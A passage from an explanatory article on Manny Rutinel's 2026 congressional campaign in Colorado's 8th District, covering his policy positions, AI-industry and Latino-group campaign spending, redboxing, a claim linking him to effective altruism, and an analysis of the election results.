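His supporters viewed the retreat differently. Javier Mabrey, a state representative who endorsed him, said voters would identify with his life story. But Mabrey also thought that supporting Medicare for All, the best-known single-payer plan, would not have stopped Rutinel from beating Evans, and he said the retreat had frustrated progressives. A national Democratic strategist, speaking anonymously, welcomed it as a better fit for the district. Colorado Pols agreed and called Rutinel smart for learning the lesson. The strategist and Colorado Pols both defended the shift as a good tactic,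 and so accepted that it was at least partly tactical.

Other supporters had different reasons. Lorena Garcia had spoken of Rutinel's cooperation on her tax bill. Lorena Villegas, a 68-year-old Democrat from Thornton, told NOTUS she was leaning toward him because of Bird's votes on immigration enforcement, which she had learned about from his ads. Judy Burris, who met him while selling empanadas at a farmers market, considered a Latino candidate a clear advantage for the district. These reasons explain why some people supported him despite the charge that he changed his positions, though they don't rebut it.

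### Positions as a candidate

Rutinel took conventional Democratic positions on most issues, and he and Bird agreed far more often than their attacks on each other suggested. Housing was one of their few policy differences. He wanted Congress to reward cities that changed their zoning to allow more affordable homes near transit, while she wanted the federal government to stay out of zoning.

Immigration was central to his campaign. He wanted to require ICE agents to have judicial warrants and visible identification, and to ban them from wearing masks. He said deportations should focus on violent criminals. He also supported a path to citizenship, which the voter guide Guides.vote describes as covering people brought to the country as children and the immigrants who have lived there longest. In response to the guide's question about whether he would dismantle ICE, he listed restrictions on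 the agency without saying yes or no.

The campaign website shows a small change in emphasis. In November 2026, the main text of Manny for Colorado's *Manny Rutinel for Congress* promised to "lower costs, take on corruption, and fight for working families like mine." Its search-engine summary, which is probably older, still promised to "stop ICE from terrorizing our communities." Rutinel had not withdrawn his proposals on ICE, but the main text gave other issues more prominence.

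He wanted billionaires to pay more in taxes and Congress to close corporate tax loopholes. He attacked the Republican tax cuts but did not directly say whether he would vote to continue them when they expire in 2029. He also supported a proposed state ballot measure to tax higher incomes at higher rates.

To reduce health costs, he also planned to cap the price of essential drugs, limit insulin to $35 a month and give Medicare more power to negotiate prices. Bird attacked him for voting for a 2026 state budget that cut Medicaid to help close a deficit of roughly $1.5 billion. All but one Democrat in the legislature had voted for the budget, and Rutinel blamed Congress for the shortfall.

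Rutinel said he would ban members of Congress from trading stocks and former members from becoming lobbyists. He hoped to serve on the Oversight Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Rutinel cited his state record on AI as a guide to what he would do in Congress. He said Colorado's laws protected consumers and workers while setting "a reasonable floor" that kept careless businesses from undercutting responsible ones. That record included the transparency rules in the Colorado AI Act, which lawmakers had repealed and replaced shortly before the voter guide appeared.

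He did not propose a specific federal bill in that answer. His failed 2025 whistleblower bill is the clearest sign of what he might want for the most advanced models. He wanted data centers to have safeguards for water and public lands, and he did not want their electricity use to raise other customers' bills.

### The claim about effective altruism

The day after the June primary, the newsletter Transformer wrote that Rutinel had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour. Many of its members work to reduce farm animal suffering or the dangers of advanced AI.

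As evidence, Transformer cited Rutinel's two AI bills, his long history of animal welfare work and a January post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post recommended that the community support him because of his work on farm animals. The newsletter also reported donations to his campaign from people at AI companies.

The forum post is the most direct link between Rutinel and effective altruism. It shows that at least one person writing for the movement saw him as an ally, but not that he considered himself part of it. Transformer did not report that he had joined an effective altruist group, worked for one or described himself as an effective altruist.

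Rutinel's interests overlap with those of effective altruism but may have other origins. He gave up meat in about 2009, before the movement had its name. The phrase "animal liberation" in his Reddit posts goes back to a 1975 book by Peter Singer, a philosopher who later helped inspire the movement, but many kinds of animal rights activists use it. The Colorado AI Act was mainly a civil rights and consumer measure. The whistleblower bill, which focuses on the most advanced AI models, is closer to the movement's concerns.

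"Ties" is therefore a fair word for shared causes and some shared supporters, but this evidence does not show that Rutinel is a member. His praise for Colorado's ranchers also fits poorly with the reason the forum post gave for supporting him.

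## The 2026 race for Congress: money and votes

Both House elections held in the 8th Congressional District before 2026 were decided by less than a percentage point. Yadira Caraveo, a Democrat, won the new seat by 48.4% to 47.7% in 2022, and Gabe Evans took it from her by 49.0% to 48.2% in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Gabe Evans (R) and Manny Rutinel (D) are running* (2026). Colorado Public Radio (2026) reported margins of under 1,600 votes in the first race and under 2,500 in the second. Donald Trump carried the district by less than two points in 2024. In July 2026 the major forecasters still called the House race a toss-up, but Rutinel won it by about 15 points.

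Close elections had made campaigns in the district expensive. Super PACs may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. They spent $16.6 million there in 2022 and more than $23 million by late October 2024, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The 2026 race attracted similar sums, and people and groups interested in AI policy supplied some of the money in the Democratic primary.

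### The Democratic primary

Rutinel entered the race in January 2025 with a launch video that drew 1.5 million views on TikTok. He had raised $2.1 million by the end of September, when Axios' *Top Democratic contenders emerge in 8th District primary race* (2025) described a crowded field shrinking to him and Shannon Bird. Bird raised just under $390,000 in the third quarter. State Treasurer Dave Young raised $90,000 and Amie Baca-Oehlert about $72,000, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado’s congressional incumbents, Democratic challengers pull in strong fundraising numbers* (2025). By June, the ballot listed only Rutinel, Bird and Evan Munsing, a Marine veteran who had already dropped out.

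Rutinel and Bird agreed on most policy, so they argued about who should represent the district and who could win it. Rutinel said that a district that is about 40% Latino should have a Latino representative, and that he could win back Latino voters by speaking to them in Spanish. In a June debate, he asked Bird why she did not want Latino representation. She replied that she had lived in the district for nearly 25 years and knew it well.

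His argument had limited force in November because Evans, whose maternal grandparents were Mexican immigrants, is also Latino. Evans had also beaten Caraveo, a Latina Democrat, in 2024.

Bird presented herself as the safer choice, a moderate who could appeal to independents and some Republicans. Julie Duran Mullica, an Adams County commissioner who endorsed her, told NOTUS that Rutinel had failed to connect with moderate voters. Tyler Sandberg, a Republican consultant, called Rutinel the "ideal candidate for Republicans in a tough environment." Sandberg had an interest in making Democrats doubt Rutinel, but many already shared his view. One Democratic strategist thought Rutinel had "a lot of baggage" but would probably win anyway because the year was so good for Democrats.

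Rutinel and Bird disagreed most sharply over immigration. Rutinel ran ads attacking Bird's 2025 committee vote against limits on cooperation with ICE. Bird said she had objected to fines for state employees who shared data with the agency. She said she missed the floor vote because of a family medical emergency and would have voted yes. She had also broken with her party on the issue in 2023, when she voted against a ban on local governments renting jail beds to ICE.

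The Associated Press called the primary for Rutinel at 7:40 p.m. on June 30, 2026, when he led by 26 points. He finished with 62.8% of the vote. He led by 31 points in Adams County, 29 in Weld County and 18 in the small part of Larimer County in the district, according to Decision Desk HQ (2026).

The number of votes he received is less certain, but it was probably about 50,000. Some accounts give his total as 80,274, the sum of Decision Desk HQ's three county figures, but those figures are probably all votes cast in the race. If Rutinel alone had received that many, about 128,000 people would have voted in the Democratic primary, which is implausibly high compared with the roughly 287,000 who voted in the district in November.

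Bird conceded and asked her supporters to back Rutinel. Some were reluctant. Bob Grant, a Thornton voter, told Colorado Public Radio he doubted that Rutinel had the experience to beat Evans.

### Candidate money and outside money

A candidate's committee accepts donations under legal limits and decides how to spend them. Outside groups can spend far more, but the candidate does not control that money. Many accounts of the race combine the two kinds of spending, so the table lists them separately.

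| | For Rutinel | For his opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary: raised by the candidate | More than $4 million | About $2.2 million (Bird) |
| Primary: spent by outside groups | More than $5 million | $1.5 million to $1.7 million (Bird) |
| General election: spent by the candidate | Just over $3 million from the primary to September 30 | $4.2 million by September 30 (Evans) |
| General election: spent by super PACs to October 20 | $8.6 million | $10.4 million (Evans) |

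The candidates' primary totals come from The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary*. The outside totals come from Toomer's *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado’s 8th Congressional District* (2026), except the higher figure for Bird, which comes from other reports. The general election figures come from Colorado Newsline's *Millions from Musk, Super-PACS in Colorado 8th District Race* (2026), which used federal filings.

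Most of Bird's outside help came from groups that work to elect women or protect abortion rights. The largest was Women Vote, the super PAC of Emily's List, which spent about $1.3 million on ads attacking Rutinel.

Latino political groups and one technology investor supplied most of Rutinel's outside help. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* counted $5.5 million from groups with ties to the technology industry:

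- Latino Victory Fund spent $2 million, and the affiliated Latino Victory Project $1 million.
- Somos PAC, which supports Latino Democrats and had never before endorsed in a primary, spent $1.3 million. It also gave money to Nuestro PAC, which spent $315,000 on ads against Bird.
- You Can Push Back spent $977,000. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who favors AI regulation, is its only funder.

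The groups' "ties to the technology industry" differ. Larsen paid for all of You Can Push Back's spending, and the group had also helped Alex Bores, a New York candidate known for supporting AI rules. Somos has a looser link. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy gave it $2 million through a related nonprofit, but Somos is active in many places, so the donation does not show that they intended the money for this race. Latino Victory Project does not report its donors.

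Technology workers also gave directly to Rutinel's campaign. Axios put the total from employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at $265,000. Transformer counted more than $250,000 from people at AI companies, including over $160,000 from Anthropic staff. These were personal donations, which federal law capped at $3,500 per person per election, so they did not break his promise never to take money from corporate PACs. They made up about 6% of what he had raised by June. On primary night, he told supporters that he wanted to get "dark money" (political spending by groups that do not name their donors) out of politics, although some of the groups helping him did not name theirs.

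### Public First Action's $2 million

Latino Victory Fund reported spending $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against Bird. The ads for Rutinel began on June 9 and June 16, as voters were receiving their ballots. The day after the primary, Transformer reported that the money came from Public First Action, which had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. Public First Action is a nonprofit that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, and its disclosed donors include Anthropic.

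Before the election, voters could see that Latino Victory Fund had paid for the ads but not where it got the money. Federal law requires a super PAC to report large ad purchases within a day or two but lets it wait until its next regular report to name its donors. Latino Victory Fund's next report was due in July, so anyone who looked up the ads in June would have found a Latino political group and no mention of AI. Even the July report would not name the people behind Public First Action, because a nonprofit of its type generally does not have to disclose its donors.

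Public First Action confirmed the transfer when Transformer asked. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said it expected Latino Victory Fund to list the contributions in its next report. He added that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads. That may be accurate, since a donor can give to a group without choosing its ads. But Public First Action gave exactly the amount that Latino Victory Fund spent on this race, so it's hard to believe that it did not know where the money would go.

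The arrangement was legal. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates for stricter campaign finance rules, said it was fairly uncommon for one PAC to route money through another with its own electoral history. She compared it to "pop-up" super PACs, which form shortly before an election so that their donors stay hidden until afterward. She also offered a more ordinary explanation, that a group like Latino Victory Fund may be better at getting its voters to the polls. The fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, eight months before these ads, so it did not start supporting him just to pass the money on.

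Public First Action may have had another reason for keeping quiet. Transformer cited a New York Times report that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, had discouraged the top AI groups from spending in Rutinel's race. Public First Action had been more open earlier in the year, when it supported the California candidate Scott Wiener through another PAC and disclosed this well before election day.

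### Redboxing

A campaign may not privately tell a super PAC what to put in its ads, but it can publish its wishes. This is called redboxing, after the red borders campaigns often put around such instructions. The Campaign Legal Center found that more than 200 federal candidates did it in 2022, according to Colorado Newsline's *How mysterious super PACs and ‘redboxing’ are influencing Colorado’s Democratic primaries*.

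Rutinel's campaign put its instructions on a page called the *Manny Rutinel Media Kit* (2026). In the April 24 version, the campaign wrote that district residents aged 25 or older "need to see" the message on YouTube, and that newly registered Democrats and people who had voted in at least one of the last four Democratic primaries need to get it by mail, on Meta's platforms and on internet-connected television. The page also supplied video footage and photographs for ads.

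The page's two messages for voters were that fighting Trump was personal for Rutinel, the son of a single immigrant mother, and that Bird was the only Democrat to vote with Republicans on ICE. It does not mention AI.

Latino Victory Fund's ads followed these messages closely. The ad that attacked Bird's committee vote also said that Democrats "came together to stop ICE" and that "this fight is personal" to Rutinel. All three points are on the campaign's page in nearly the same words. On June 4, Rutinel's campaign added text messages to the channels requested in its instructions. Four days later, Latino Victory announced another $1 million for television, digital and text advertising.

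The similar wording suggests that the group read the page, which is the purpose of a redbox. It is not evidence of private contact, since anyone could have copied the text. Bird's campaign also used a redbox, telling its allies in June which weeks to run "contrast messaging" (attacks) on television. Neither campaign told Colorado Newsline whether it would support a bill in Congress to ban the practice.

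### Donors' motives and the effect of the money

Federal filings can show who paid for an ad, when, and which candidate it supported or opposed, though sometimes only after the vote. They are much weaker evidence of why a candidate holds a view. Rutinel had sponsored his two AI bills in 2024 and 2025, before these groups spent anything on the primary, so his record more likely attracted the money than resulted from it. Bird had opposed the Colorado AI Act, saying it went too far and would stifle innovation, so donors who wanted AI rules had a clear choice. The donations could still influence what Rutinel does in Congress, but the 2026 filings can't show whether they will.

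The ads probably did not decide the primary, although they may have widened the margin. Rutinel's own ads about Bird's ICE votes swayed at least one voter, Lorena Villegas, so the message could work. But Rutinel had led in fundraising since the previous year, and traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, had made him the favorite in December. He then won by about 30 points, a margin that $2 million of spending in the last three weeks is unlikely to explain.

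### The general election campaign

Rutinel spent more than $3.7 million on the primary and had a little over $600,000 left for the general election at the end of June, less than a sixth of what Evans held (Woodruff, 2026, *In Colorado, Democratic Nominees for Congress Outraise Republican Rivals*). In July the Democrats' House campaign committee added him to Red to Blue, its program for candidates trying to win Republican seats (Kim, 2026, *House Democrats back Rutinel in toss-up 8th Congressional District*).

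By October 20, super PACs had spent $18.9 million on the general election, twice as much as in Colorado's three other competitive House races combined. Only two House races in the country had drawn more total spending by campaigns and PACs, Colorado Newsline reported. The Congressional Leadership Fund, tied to House Speaker Mike Johnson, spent the most for Evans, more than $6 million. No Going Back PAC, linked to Trump, spent $1.5 million, Americans for Prosperity $843,000 and Elon Musk's America PAC $344,000. House Majority PAC provided $4.3 million, half of Rutinel's super PAC support. The League of Conservation Voters' super PAC also backed him.

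None of the groups Colorado Newsline named exists mainly to influence AI policy, although Musk owns a large stake in an AI developer. The AI money was most visible in the primary, where the ads it helped pay for were about other issues. When AI came up in a primary debate, Rutinel said Coloradans needed a representative who understood the technology and would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies."

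Farming was a natural subject for Evans, who owns a small cattle herd and calls himself a beef producer. The Colorado Sun had predicted in October 2025 that agriculture would matter as much as in the two previous elections, and Republicans campaigned on Rutinel's old statements about meat. He answered that he opposed bad actors in the meat and dairy industries, not the industries themselves. Ben Rainbolt, a former head of the Rocky Mountain Farmers Union, had predicted before the primary that people in Weld and Adams counties would not vote for Rutinel once they heard those statements.

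Immigration probably hurt Evans, as it hurt Republicans elsewhere with many Latino voters. In *The districts that reveal Latinos' rebellion against Donald Trump*, Mesa (2026) reports that Mike Madrid, a Republican strategist who studies the Latino vote, blamed the party's losses on immigration raids as well as the economy. Two Republican incumbents in Miami publicly criticized the crackdown during their campaigns, and both came within a point of losing.

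A September poll still had Evans and Rutinel essentially tied. A Republican firm conducted it for a conservative nonprofit that was backing Evans (Paul, 2026, *8th Congressional District race is essentially tied, poll shows*). The poll may have been wrong, or undecided voters may have moved heavily toward Rutinel in the last six weeks.

### The result

Rutinel defeated Evans on November 3, 2026, by 55.51% to 40.6% in the certified results, according to Focal News' *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election* (2026). The Associated Press called the race at 9:49 p.m. Colorado time on election night.

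A widely copied total of 286,502 votes for Rutinel is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean that about 517,000 people voted in the district. Voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots statewide (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*), an average of about 342,000 for each of Colorado's eight districts, which have roughly equal populations. The 286,502 figure makes sense as the total for all candidates, in which case Rutinel received about 159,000 votes and Evans about 116,000.

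The result was a swing of almost 16 points from Evans's narrow win in 2024. Latino voters account for part of it. Nationally, Latinos favored Democratic House candidates by 60% to 35% in an NBC News exit poll, a shift of 22 points from 2024, when Kamala Harris won them by 51% to 48% according to a Pew Research Center study. Even if Latinos cast 40% of the district's votes, a shift of that size would have moved the overall margin by less than nine points. Their share was probably lower, because Latinos are more likely than other residents to be children or noncitizens. Other voters must have moved too, unless the district's Latinos swung much further than Latinos elsewhere.

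Statewide results suggest that Rutinel did about as well as a typical Democrat would have. In 2024 Harris won Colorado by 11 points while Trump won the district by almost two, so the district was about 13 points more Republican than the state. In 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper won reelection by about 26 points, and Phil Weiser, the Democratic candidate for governor, won by about 28. Rutinel's margin was 11 points smaller than Hickenlooper's and 13 smaller than Weiser's, close to the 2024 gap. Democrats also unseated Republicans in the 4th and 5th districts, which had both been much safer for Republicans than the 8th.

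This comparison makes a large personal advantage or penalty for Rutinel unlikely, but smaller effects could have canceled out. He may have gained votes as a Spanish-speaking Latino and lost some over his statements on meat. He also ran against an incumbent, which is usually harder, so he may have performed slightly better than matching the district's normal lean suggests.

Super PACs spent more to help Evans, so their money does not explain the margin either. By late October 2024, they had spent $12.5 million to help Caraveo and about $10.6 million to help Evans, and Caraveo lost.

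Rutinel won in November 2026, though some Democrats had feared he could not. They may still have been right that Bird was the stronger candidate. They were worried about a close race, and in a year this favorable to Democrats she would probably have won too.
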